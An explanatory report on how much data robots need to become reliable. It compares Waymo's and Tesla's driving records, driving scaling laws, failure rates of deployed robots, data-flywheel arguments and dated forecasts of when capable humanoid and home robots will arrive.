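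Rhoda AI uses generated video to control robots directly instead of to train another policy. The company pretrains a model on internet video, and during a task the model generates a short video of the robot's next movements and converts it into commands. Co-founder Andrew Wooten told Koetsier, in *Rhoda AI*, that collecting robot data on the scale of the internet is "never going to scale".

Wooten says Rhoda's robots learn complex tasks from 8 to 10 hours of robot data, compared with more than 10,000 for other approaches. The interview includes no success rates. The comparison is also uneven, because Rhoda uses those hours to adapt a pretrained model, while other companies use their much larger datasets to build a general model. GEN-1 needed only about one hour of robot data per task after its own pretraining.

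## The record of driverless cars and working robots

Driving is the only physical skill with a wide range of rare situations that has gone from research to a public service with nobody at the controls, so it offers a rough check on the estimates so far. Waymo opened its service after about 20 million real miles. Tesla's customers had driven about 500 times that distance before its driverless taxis carried passengers in large numbers. Robots that handle objects have a much shorter record, mostly from a few narrow jobs.

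### Waymo's miles and crashes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. Its cars had taken ten years to drive their first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and one more year to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. A safety driver was at the wheel for nearly all of those 20 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, they amount to about 670,000 hours, or 76 years of continuous driving. Waymo had also driven more than 10 billion miles in simulation.

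Waymo needed more than two years to drive its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2023) announced that total along with two collisions serious enough to report to the police. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million such miles. It drove 50.7 million of them in the second quarter of 2026, about 3.9 million a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

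Waymo compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same parts of the same cities. The published percentages and differences imply these counts:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Anyone injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

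With only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be almost three times the observed rate, but that would still be about 15% of the human rate. The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo corrects for this only in the second row, so the reductions in the other two are probably somewhat too small. The comparison leaves out freeways.

A peer-reviewed analysis of about 56 million driverless miles also found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied all types of crash over roughly 50 million miles. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

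These results don't show how often Waymo's cars kill people, because the first row combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's mileage has only just approached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated as the minimum needed to assess the death rate of a fleet that has had no deaths. The record also spans many versions of the software. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped.

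More data could not prevent all of the remaining crashes. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of 183, are rear-end collisions. Waymo has 48% fewer of these than human drivers would, compared with 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, and a car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind.

### Tesla's 10 billion miles

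Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner watches the road and remains responsible. In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", as quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk*.

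Musk didn't show how he reached that number. He gave it during an argument about whether Nvidia threatened Tesla's lead in driverless cars, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026), so a large requirement helped his case. He had previously said 6 billion miles would be needed, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026).

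Tesla passed the 10-billion-mile mark in about early May 2026. Carscoops reports a total of 10.03 billion miles, 3.7 billion of them in cities, and says the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day. At 30 miles an hour, 10 billion miles is about 330 million hours, or 38,000 years. The daily mileage is about 110 years of driving, more than twenty times the amount of video that Figure's app collects in a day.

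The conversion from miles to years depends on the speed. Waymo's researchers used a set of city recordings that averaged 12.5 miles an hour, and at that speed 10 billion miles would take 91,000 years. This is close to Goldberg's 100,000 years only by coincidence.

When Tesla reached 10 billion miles, owners still had to supervise their cars. Its taxi service was further along, but small. In July, Tesla said the taxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Lambert puts their best week, in October, at 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring. In Austin alone, Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles that week, slightly more than Waymo's spring weekly average of 406,000 there.

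Tesla announced on December 2 that its taxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, although Kothari says it was unclear whether the total included supervised miles. By then Tesla had more than 1,300 taxis. According to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, it was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida, and its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had drivers.

Tesla's driverless service grew quickly in the months after its fleet reached the mileage Musk had named, but this is weak evidence that his number was right. Tesla was also adding cars, choosing where they could drive and improving the software, and it could have launched the same service at 7 billion miles or 15 billion if it had accepted a different level of risk.

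The safety of the taxis is harder to judge than Waymo's. A run of 380,000 miles without an injury would prove little. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one injury crash every 265,000 miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have a 24% chance of such a run. Electrek reports 14 crashes in about the first 800,000 miles the taxis drove in Austin, and calculates a crash rate about four times that of human drivers. But operators of automated cars have to report even slight contact, which people rarely report to the police, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

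Tesla's newer two-seat taxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened in driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver on board.

### Why Waymo needed fewer miles

Waymo opened a driverless service with 20 million miles of experience, more than five years before Tesla reached 10 billion. If mileage alone determined reliability, Tesla should have been far ahead. In the tail model with *s* = 2, a fleet with 500 times as many miles would fail about 22 times less often (√500).

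Part of the explanation is that Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, while Tesla relies on cameras. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar measures shapes to the millimetre, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through fog and heavy rain. A car that measures the distance to a pedestrian directly doesn't have to learn to infer it from images, so it needs fewer examples of pedestrians in odd clothes or poor light.

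Waymo also maps each city in detail beforehand, so its cars mainly have to detect what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Tesla's system doesn't depend on such maps, so it is easier to use everywhere but has more to work out on each trip. Waymo narrowed the problem by operating in only a few cities, and Tesla has recently done something similar with its taxis.

A third difference is that a separate system checks the path Waymo's main network proposes against physical limits and traffic law before the car acts. Such a system can block some dangerous plans in situations absent from the main network's training data. Waymo calls this check essential to running driverless cars at scale.

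Simulation lets Waymo practise and test on rare events far more often than they occur, even those its fleet has met only once. In its simulator, other vehicles react when the Waymo car brakes or swerves, unlike in a replay of recorded traffic. An AI program called the Waymo Critic checks driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles for mistakes, so that engineers can spend their time on the hardest cases.

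Finally, the miles differ. Tesla's total counts distance driven with the system switched on and doesn't show how many of those miles its engineers used for training. Most of the total was driven outside cities. The owner was watching throughout, so a mile without a crash is evidence about the car and its owner together.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately, for instance by training Waymo's system without lidar on the same roads. Waymo also has an interest in attributing its success to the features that distinguish it from Tesla. Tesla's driverless miles in Austin are evidence against the claim that a car must have lidar and detailed maps to drive without supervision. Tesla hasn't published a record comparable to Waymo's, so we don't yet know whether a camera-only fleet can match Waymo's crash rates.

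### Scaling laws for driving

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers measured how a driving model improves with data and computing power. They used 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. That is 51 years of driving, slightly less than the 57 years of human recordings used to train GEN-1.

The model doesn't see camera images. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users over the past five seconds, the layout of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicts how eight road users will move over the next eleven seconds. The team trained 84 versions with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters and fitted the prediction error with a formula borrowed from language models:

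*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training examples. The second and third terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. *E* is the error that would remain even if both were unlimited, partly because nobody can predict exactly when a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

The team found that, for a fixed amount of computing power *C*, the best model size *N* grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples *D* in proportion to *C*^0.44. With ten times the computing power, a developer should use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, so they needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most of the recordings show ordinary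 driving, such as going straight, and a model must process a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. This is a milder form of the problem that Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity.

The error levelled off more than a plain power law would predict, so the team added a constant:

*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*^*b* + *L*∞

The floor *L*∞ may be the true unpredictability of traffic. It may also reflect the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples or the simplified description of the scene, in which case more varied data or richer sensor input could lower it.

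The team then had the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell along the same kind of curve as pretraining computing power rose, and models with lower prediction error failed less often. Prediction error was a less reliable guide to performance in the robot-arm experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of the driving models and kept their design fixed.

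These curves can't be used to check Musk's 10 billion miles because the failures all happened in simulation and include driving too timidly, which makes them much more common than crashes. Baniodeh and colleagues also warn that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish that failures follow a power law. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that simulated drivers trained by imitation improved until they had seen about 20,000 traffic scenes, then improved very little. Average scores in a simulator can level off while a car is still unprepared for most rare situations.

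The study also measured how much a car can learn by watching others. The team trained some models only on the movements of surrounding road users and tested them on the Waymo car's own driving. Ten observed miles were worth two to three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. For robots, the closest equivalent to an observed mile is video of people at work. Such video is probably worth less to robots than observed miles were to the driving models, because the same car recorded both the observed and the demonstrated miles, and because other cars move much like a Waymo, while a human hand moves quite differently from a gripper.

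### Robots that handle objects at work

Package sorting has one of the longest records of any learned manipulation skill. *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) reports that Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 200,000 hours of data from machines that sorted 100 million packages. That is an average of 500 packages an hour.

Ambi's machines run without an operator, but Goldberg says they drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps out. If "a few" means three, the failure rate is about 0.6%, which the machines reached after 23 years of recorded work on a single job. A robot that failed at that rate on each step would complete a 100-step job without a mistake only about 55% of the time (0.994^100).

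Ambi may not need a lower failure rate, since a dropped package costs little. The rate also reflects a tradeoff between speed and care, because a slower machine would probably drop fewer packages. Even so, 200,000 hours did not make failures rare enough for a home.

Other working robots have failure rates of the same order or higher. The canteen robot failed on 2.8% of its attempts, and Xiaomi's improved nut-inserting robot on 2%. Neither figure measures how often a person had to step in, which can be less than the failure rate if the robot recovers by itself.

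The number of interventions per hour determines whether a robot saves labour. Suppose each call for help takes a remote operator two minutes. At three calls an hour, a robot needs six minutes of the operator's time, so one person could look after at most ten robots, and fewer in practice because calls overlap. At thirty calls an hour, each robot needs a full-time operator and saves no labour. The industry panel convened by Huxiu also treated the number of robots per remote supervisor as the key measure of whether customers earn back their money.

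Some of the best evidence about contact with the physical world comes from street cleaning. Peng Pai of Coowa told the panel that a sweeping robot has to press its brush against the kerb to reach leaves and cigarette ends, but pressing too hard damages the brush. Coowa has no reliable way to sense the contact by touch, so a small model estimates it from how squashed the brush looks on camera. This works well enough for a commercial service, although a brush can withstand much rougher handling than a wine glass.

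Home robots are at an earlier stage. The Beijing cleaning robot works beside a human cleaner, and *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* names Weave Robotics and 1X as companies whose staff can take over a home robot remotely when it can't do a task. Guo Junliang of Spirit AI told Huxiu that home use is still far from meeting commercial requirements. He also sees little profit in highly specialised factory lines, where conventional machines already do the work. He expects robots to succeed first in shops and factories that need some flexibility but have few people near the robot.

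### The data flywheel

Goldberg proposes that paying customers fund the data collection needed to close the 100,000-year gap. A company starts with one valuable job in which the objects vary but the surroundings stay much the same. It combines learned models with conventional engineering to make the robot reliable enough to sell. The robots record everything they do, and the company trains on the recordings. The improved robots can then take on a related job and collect data on that too.

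Goldberg calls the conventional part "good old-fashioned engineering". It includes software that calculates joint angles from geometry and planners that find paths without collisions. Engineers can test and replace each module separately, which is much harder with a single network that turns images directly into movements. He expects learned models to surpass conventional engineering eventually, but sees it as a way to get robots working sooner.

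Goldberg gives Waymo and Ambi as examples of the flywheel. Waymo went on to merging on highways, and Ambi went from sorting packages to stacking them, which is a very different task. But he doesn't report how much the sorting data reduced the amount of data needed for stacking, so the example shows that a company can enter a second market, but not whether data from the first job helped.

Paxton doubts that deployed robots usually collect valuable training data. In *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, he argues that useful work requires success rates of about 97% to 99.9% or more, which pushes developers towards tightly constrained jobs. A robot in such a job rarely meets anything new, so its recordings add little to a general model's training.

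Working robots produce less useful data as they improve, because useful failures become rarer. An operator typically corrects each failure once, which gives the developer a single example rather than a thorough exploration of what went wrong. Each installation also needs a support team. Paxton concludes that developers would often learn more by employing people to look for new tasks and record them.

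He makes an exception for driving, a single task valuable enough to justify collecting almost unlimited data. He adds that even Tesla's huge stock of miles had not been enough for it to remove the human drivers from its taxis. Tesla has since removed them in several cities, so the example now supports only the weaker point that doing so took billions of miles. He also makes an exception for homes, because they keep producing new situations, though he calls remote help there an "excruciating" way to collect data.

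Goldberg and Paxton disagree mainly about how much experience carries over from one job to the next. The experiments with robot arms support Paxton's view of repeated data, because extra demonstrations of the same objects in the same places soon stopped helping. They provide less evidence about whether data from one job helps with a similar one. A useful test would train two policies for package stacking, one with the sorting data and one without, and compare how many stacking demonstrations each needs.

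### What a large fleet would collect

If a successful flywheel put 10,000 robots to work for 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, they would log 48 million hours annually, or about 5,500 years of experience. At that rate, they would need about seven years to match the driving time in Tesla's 10 billion miles and about 18 to match Goldberg's 100,000 years. They would log Ambi's 200,000 hours, which took roughly four years to collect, in less than a day and a half of work.

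Most of those hours would repeat one another. Suppose the policy learns something new only from the moments around a failure, and each failure yields ten seconds of useful recording.

| How often each robot fails | Failures a year | Useful recording a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three times an hour | 144 million | 400,000 hours |
| Once in ten hours | 4.8 million | 13,000 hours |
| Once in a thousand hours | 48,000 | 130 hours |

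The ten-second figure is a guess, and successful work in unfamiliar places would also be useful. The table illustrates Paxton's point that a data flywheel loses its supply of failures as the robots improve. The total in the first row is close to the amount of data used to pretrain GEN-1, although many of the 144 million failures would be the same few mistakes. In the last row, engineers or simulators would have to turn each failure into many training examples.

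The tail model gives a similar result. If the company already had 480,000 hours of comparable experience before it put the fleet to work, one year of operation would multiply its data about a hundredfold, which at *s* = 2 cuts the failure rate tenfold. A second tenfold cut would take another century at the same fleet size. To keep improving at a useful speed, the company would have to greatly enlarge the fleet or learn more from each failure.

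Where the robots work matters as much as how many there are. Ten thousand robots in fifty similar warehouses would collect data from only fifty settings, while one robot in each of ten thousand homes would collect it from ten thousand. The home fleet would learn far more per hour, but home robots are the hardest to make useful.

Pathak called this a chicken-and-egg problem. AgiBot's humanoid costs 308,100 yuan, so 10,000 of them would cost about $450 million. Few customers would buy the robots before they worked, and a company that paid for the fleet itself would also have to pay the people standing by. A developer can get past this by first selling a robot for a narrow job, as Ambi did, but then the data comes only from that job.

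### What carries over from driving to handling objects

Tesla never faced this difficulty, because its cars are useful before they can drive themselves. Owners buy the car and do the driving, and on every trip the car records what its cameras see and how the driver steers and brakes. People also spend billions of hours cooking and cleaning, but their hands carry no sensors, and a robot arm that can't yet cook is of no use to a household. Wearable recorders and Figure's app are attempts to collect similar free demonstrations, but they don't record the forces involved.

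Driving is also a single task with few controls. A car needs to set its direction and speed, and Waymo's model describes each road user's movement as a change in position on a flat map. A two-armed mobile robot has to control at least 18 quantities, by Paxton's count, and do thousands of jobs. Traffic law and lane markings make other people's behaviour more predictable on a road than in a kitchen.

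The biggest difference between driving and handling objects is contact. A simulator that gets movement and visibility right can prepare a car for many rare events, but handling objects also depends on contact physics, which simulators reproduce poorly. Waymo's simulated miles were therefore probably more useful than simulated hours of cooking would be.

Some of Waymo's methods should still transfer to robots. A robot maker could add sensors, like the wrist camera in the peg-insertion experiments, instead of waiting for data to make up for missing ones. It could begin in a limited set of places, hand unfamiliar situations to remote operators, and put an independent check between the policy and the motors. That check might limit grip force or stop the arm when a child comes close. It couldn't judge whether a towel is properly folded, but it could prevent some injuries.

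Most mistakes in handling objects do little damage, so a company can put a robot to work while it still fails several times an hour, as Ambi did, whereas a driverless car has to be extremely safe on its first day without a driver. Developers of warehouse robots can therefore start collecting working experience much earlier than Waymo could. A home robot benefits less because it shares a room with people and may be carrying a knife or a pan of hot oil. A car moving at low speed can often stop safely when its software can't handle a situation, but a robot that stops while holding the pan is still a danger to people nearby.

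## Forecasts of when capable robots will arrive

Forecasts of capable robots range from late 2027 to some time after 2036. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as capable, since a machine that carries parts around a factory may arrive many years before one that parents would leave alone with a toddler. Few forecasters start from an estimate of how much data the robot will need.

### Dated forecasts

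Elon Musk gave his latest forecast date at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026 (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026; Ifeng, *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会*, 2026). *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs* (Phillips, 2026) reports a much bolder one. In 2025 The Robot Report summarised what Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected of humanoids, and published a UC Berkeley News interview in which Goldberg disagreed.

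Since 2018, Brooks has published predictions with dates attached. He reviewed them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and again that summer in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

The websites Metaculus and Manifold collect forecasts from the public. Metaculus pools its users' predictions, and Manifold users bet play money. Some of the forecasts are probabilities, such as those for Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* and Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*.

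| Forecaster | What counts as arrival | When | Data estimate behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2026 | Tesla makes a useful humanoid at scale and delivers the first ones to other companies | About the end of 2027 | None given |
| Musk and Huang, 2025 | Humanoids perform surgery, replace factory workers or serve as butlers | Within a few years | None, only an analogy with chatbots |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A general-purpose robot that learns new tasks from video is on sale for under $20,000 | 74% chance before 2030 | None given |
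| Manifold, December 2025 | A robot does household chores with high reliability | 49% chance before 2030 | None given |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | General-purpose robots build a small house on their own | August 2032 | None given |
| Musk, September 2026 | A billion humanoids produce more than all of humanity | Within a decade | None given |
| Brooks, 2018 | Customers can buy a robot that gets around almost any US home | Not before 2030, or 2035 for an affordable one | None given |
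| Goldberg, September 2025 | Humanoids perform surgery or serve as butlers | Not within ten years | The 100,000-year gap |
| Brooks, 2025 | Robots at work have hands that compare well with human ones | Not before 2036 | An argument about the kind of data, not the amount |

Several of these forecasts are compatible. Tesla could deliver humanoids to factories in 2027, and Goldberg could still be right that none will work as a butler before 2035. According to Ifeng, Tesla plans to start with dangerous, repetitive and round-the-clock industrial jobs and to move into homes later.

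Delivery is also a low bar, because a customer can receive a robot that isn't yet worth its price. On an October investor call, Musk said that Tesla still had to solve problems with the AI, mechanical reliability and service life of its humanoid, Optimus, and told investors not to expect large sales in 2027, as Yi (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

The 74% chance on Metaculus is less optimistic than it looks, because a robot could meet that definition and still fail at half the tasks it learns. Both parts of the definition nearly exist already. GEN-1.5 attempts a task after one recorded example, and Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). The forecast is therefore mainly about whether somebody will sell the two together. Only 16 people had forecast the date for building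 a house, so that date is little more than a small group's opinion.

Deepu Talla, Huang's head of robotics, is more cautious than Huang. In November 2026 he told Kwon (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, that driverless cars and wheeled factory robots had reached early commercial use, but that precise work with five fingers needed considerable further research because the robot's "brain" wasn't good enough. He gave no date. Figure, which Brett Adcock runs, describes its Index dataset as groundwork for robots that customers can order as a service, also without giving a date.

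Goldberg's forecast is the only one in the table based on an amount of data, but that amount doesn't determine the date. Closing his 100,000-year data gap would take about 1,700 years at Generalist's collection rate in late 2025, and less than seven months at the rate Figure is aiming for. His forecast of "not within ten years" must therefore come mostly from his judgement of how hard dexterity is.

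A newer estimate has the same weakness. In November 2026, Tan Ping, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said robots might need a billion hours (114,000 years) of training data to be of practical use, according to Fang (2026) of the Chinese business site Caixin. Tan based his estimate on how efficiently language models learn. It is close to Goldberg's because the method is similar. He added that some companies claim 100,000 hours of data and a few claim a million, and that nobody has a clear answer on how to trade quantity against quality.

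### How earlier forecasts turned out

Tesla has postponed deliveries of its Optimus robot to late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Musk blamed the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI. He had also raised his estimate of the miles needed for unsupervised driving.

Bettors became more pessimistic during 2025. In January, the same Manifold market put the chance of a reliable household robot before 2030 at 67%, and by December it had fallen to 49%. Some of the fall was due to the approaching deadline. If the chance of success were the same every year, 67% with five years left would become about 59% after eleven months without a success. The other ten points seem to reflect a change of opinion. The December price predates GEN-1 and GR00T 2, so it may be out of date.

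Brooks has the longest and most carefully kept record of forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, and none would carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door. In mid-2026 he marked both predictions correct, 18 months early, because he knew of no convincing demonstration of either ability. He also says nobody has yet shown a robot getting around an ordinary cluttered home, even in a laboratory. He thinks his predictions were slightly too optimistic overall.

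Two things make this record less impressive as evidence about robots. Most of the predictions take the form "no earlier than", so they can't be scored as too optimistic, however long the technology takes. The scoring also depends on strict definitions. Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not reach a major US city before 2032. By most people's standards Waymo already runs one, but Brooks objects that it relies on remote staff who give the cars instructions and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

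Brooks has also underestimated Tesla, a company he distrusts. In January 2026 he wrote that it was not on a path to a real taxi service, but by October its cars were driving more than half a million unsupervised miles a week. Still, his forecasts about home robots since 2018 have been closer to the truth than the companies' forecasts.

### A simple model of the waiting time

If data were the only obstacle, the wait would be easy to calculate:

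years to arrival = useful hours required ÷ (hours collected per year × share of those hours that are useful)

Estimates of the data needed start at about a million hours, which some robot developers consider enough for handling objects. The most ambitious companies mention 100 million hours, and Goldberg's estimate is 100,000 years, or 876 million hours. There are three published figures for the collection rate. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, or about half a million a year. Figure's Index was taking in about 16 million hours a year in August 2026, and Figure says it is on a path to a hundred times that. We assume for now that every hour is useful.

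| Useful hours required | Generalist's rate, late 2025 | Index, August 2026 | Figure's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.9 years | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 100 million | 190 years | 6.3 years | 23 days |
| 876 million | 1,700 years | 56 years | 7 months |

The longest estimated wait is more than two million times the shortest, and every input comes from someone who works on robots. The model can't produce a forecast until someone narrows the range of those inputs.

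The scenario in the top row has nearly been tested already. Dyna has trained models on up to a million hours of human video, and Index takes in a million raw hours every 23 days, but this has not produced general-purpose robots. The most recent data may not have been used in a finished model yet, but a million hours of unselected uploads is probably not enough.

An hour of Generalist's data is probably more useful for training a robot than an hour of Index's, because only Generalist's includes recorded movements.

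A constant rate is unrealistic for companies growing this fast. If Generalist doubled the hours it collects each year, starting in late 2025, it would pass 876 million hours in the eleventh year instead of after 1,700 years. Index would pass that total in the sixth year. But doubling for a decade means a thousandfold increase in yearly collection, and companies would run short of contributors who still had something new to film.

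Training on the data also takes time. The training system that Generalist described in 2025 can process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so a single pass through 100,000 years would take it 40 years. Companies can shorten this by buying more computers, but training would still add time after the data was collected.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The middle of the table is a convenient starting point. It assumes that 100 million hours are required and uses Index's August 2026 rate. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others fixed.

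| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 years |
| Half of the hours are useful | 13 years |
| A third are useful | 19 years |
| A tenth are useful | 63 years |
| Ten times fewer failures, at 24 times the data | 150 years |
| Ten times fewer failures, at 100 times the data | 630 years |
| Better methods need a tenth of the data | 8 months |
| Better methods halve the data needed every year | 1.8 years |

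A data supplier reported that a third to a half of the data from skilled collectors is usable. Figure hasn't published how much of its video passes its own checks. The useful share could also shrink as a company's collection grows, because more of each new upload resembles video it already has.

Reliability has a far larger effect. The multiplier of 24 comes from the easiest peg-insertion experiment and the one of 100 from the tail model with *s* = 2. Both apply to a robot that improves only by getting more data of the same kind. Human corrections, extra sensors and practice by trial and error should all raise reliability faster, so the 630-year figure is a reason to expect developers to use those methods, not a prediction of how long developers will take.

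The last row shows how much the timeline depends on research. If better methods halved the requirement every year, even Goldberg's 876 million hours would fall to about 61 million in less than four years, and collection at Index's present rate would have reached that total by then. This assumes that old recordings keep their full value and that the halving continues, though nobody has measured such a trend for robots.

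### Could AI research shorten the wait?

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that robots will follow quickly once AI can do all the work that people do at a computer. His argument has three steps:

- Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so an AI that could do every remote job would have these skills.
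- Machines under competent control have done skilled work for decades. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery.
- The missing part is therefore the controller, and a sufficiently capable AI could supply it.

If he is right, hours of robot data are the wrong measure. An AI that understood how objects behave might need only a few hours of practice with a new arm, about as much as a person does. There are already signs of this. Language models can direct robot arms and fly drones, according to Binder, and GEN-1.5 learned some tasks from a single recording. AI systems that write code and run experiments could also search for better training methods much faster than human researchers do.

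The first step is the weakest. A person who learns to steer a robot in an afternoon has spent decades using a body, and it isn't clear that a model could get the same sense of force and timing from computer work. An animator has to know what a falling glass looks like, but not how hard to grip one. Binder concedes that today's AI is not close to what he describes, and says nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

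A second objection is that AI can't speed up physical trials. An AI can read a thousand papers in an hour, but a robot needs about 12 seconds to fold a box whether a person or an AI designed its policy. Under the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 attempts without a failure, however intelligent the AI is.

Developers can avoid much of this by running many robots at once. A hundred robots could move those 30,000 boxes in one hour instead of the 100 hours one robot would need. Yi reports that Tesla intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots solely for practice, in what it calls the Optimus Academy. They will learn by watching people, from demonstrations and video, and by trial and error. If 10,000 of them worked eight hours a day, they would log the 3 million injury-free hours that the hypothetical safety regulator wanted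 in 38 days. But the robots would log those hours in Tesla's buildings, which would provide little evidence of how safe they are in people's homes.

Running more robots at once doesn't make each one age faster. To find out that a gearbox wears out after 20,000 hours, a company has to run one for that long, which takes more than two years without a break, or overload one and hope that the wear is similar. Brooks mentions a robot from his former company, Rethink Robotics, that had run for 35,236 hours, the equivalent of four years without a break, when it stopped work in an Oregon factory in late 2025. No humanoid of the current generation is old enough to have a comparable record.

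The long tail also limits the gains from more efficient learning. In the tail model with *s* = 2, an AI that learned ten times as much from every hour would cut failures only to about a third.

AI research will probably reduce the data a robot needs to become competent, perhaps by a lot, because researchers can compare training methods quickly and cheaply. It will do less to shorten the work of proving the robot is safe.

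### One warehouse, many factories, any home

"Capable robots" covers at least three milestones, and different evidence bears on each.

Robots are already useful when limited to a single workplace. Ambi's package sorters, the canteen robot and Coowa's street sweepers each do one kind of job in conditions their makers know well. Talla says that factories and warehouses installed about ten times as many wheeled transport robots in the past year as in the year before. The best evidence for this milestone is the record of working machines, especially how often a person has to help. Estimates that robots need hundreds of millions of hours of data don't apply to this milestone, since Ambi's machines have recorded only 200,000 hours.

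A robot is adaptable across factories if a customer can move it to a new job within days, without help from the manufacturer's engineers. Musk's date for Optimus is a forecast of when this will be possible, at least for simple work. The relevant evidence is how much data a pretrained model needs for each new task and how well it copes with unfamiliar places and parts. The evidence on data is encouraging, since GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task and reached 99% success on several. The evidence on unfamiliar places and parts is thinner, because the developers chose the tasks. Results from several customers' sites, on jobs the customers chose and with the number of interventions per hour, would be much more convincing than more demonstration videos.

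Even then, 99% may be too low. Talla lists five conditions for selling robots in the millions: accuracy across varied tasks, reliability over many repetitions, safety, cost, and people's willingness to have robots near them. More pretraining data mainly helps with accuracy.

Operating safely without supervision in any home is a much harder milestone, and the one for which the long tail matters most. The statistics of rare failures and the record of driverless cars are both directly relevant. Waymo spent about eleven years on test drives before it opened a service in one area. Even a 99% success rate on tabletop tasks is weak evidence that a robot would be safe alone in a home. Goldberg's forecast and Brooks's 2018 forecast are both about homes, although Brooks's robot would only have to get around the house, not do useful work there.

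A home robot that asks a person for help when it gets stuck could arrive much earlier than one that never needs help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every humanoid company planning to work in customers' homes intended to have somebody steer the robots remotely, which he counts against them. Customers might accept this if the robot does the chores well, the remote worker costs less than a cleaner, and they don't mind a stranger watching them.

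### Limits that more data will not remove

Hands are the most immediate limit. According to Yi, Tesla's executives said in October that most of Optimus's electromechanical design was settled but that the hands remained the hardest part, with custom gears and doubts about how long they would last. Binder disagrees that hardware is holding robots back. He points out that people have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses that have no sense of touch, and that engineers can redesign a factory so that its machines don't need fingers. That is a good argument about factories, but nobody will redesign every kitchen. Binder says his growth forecast doesn't depend on robots replacing babysitters.

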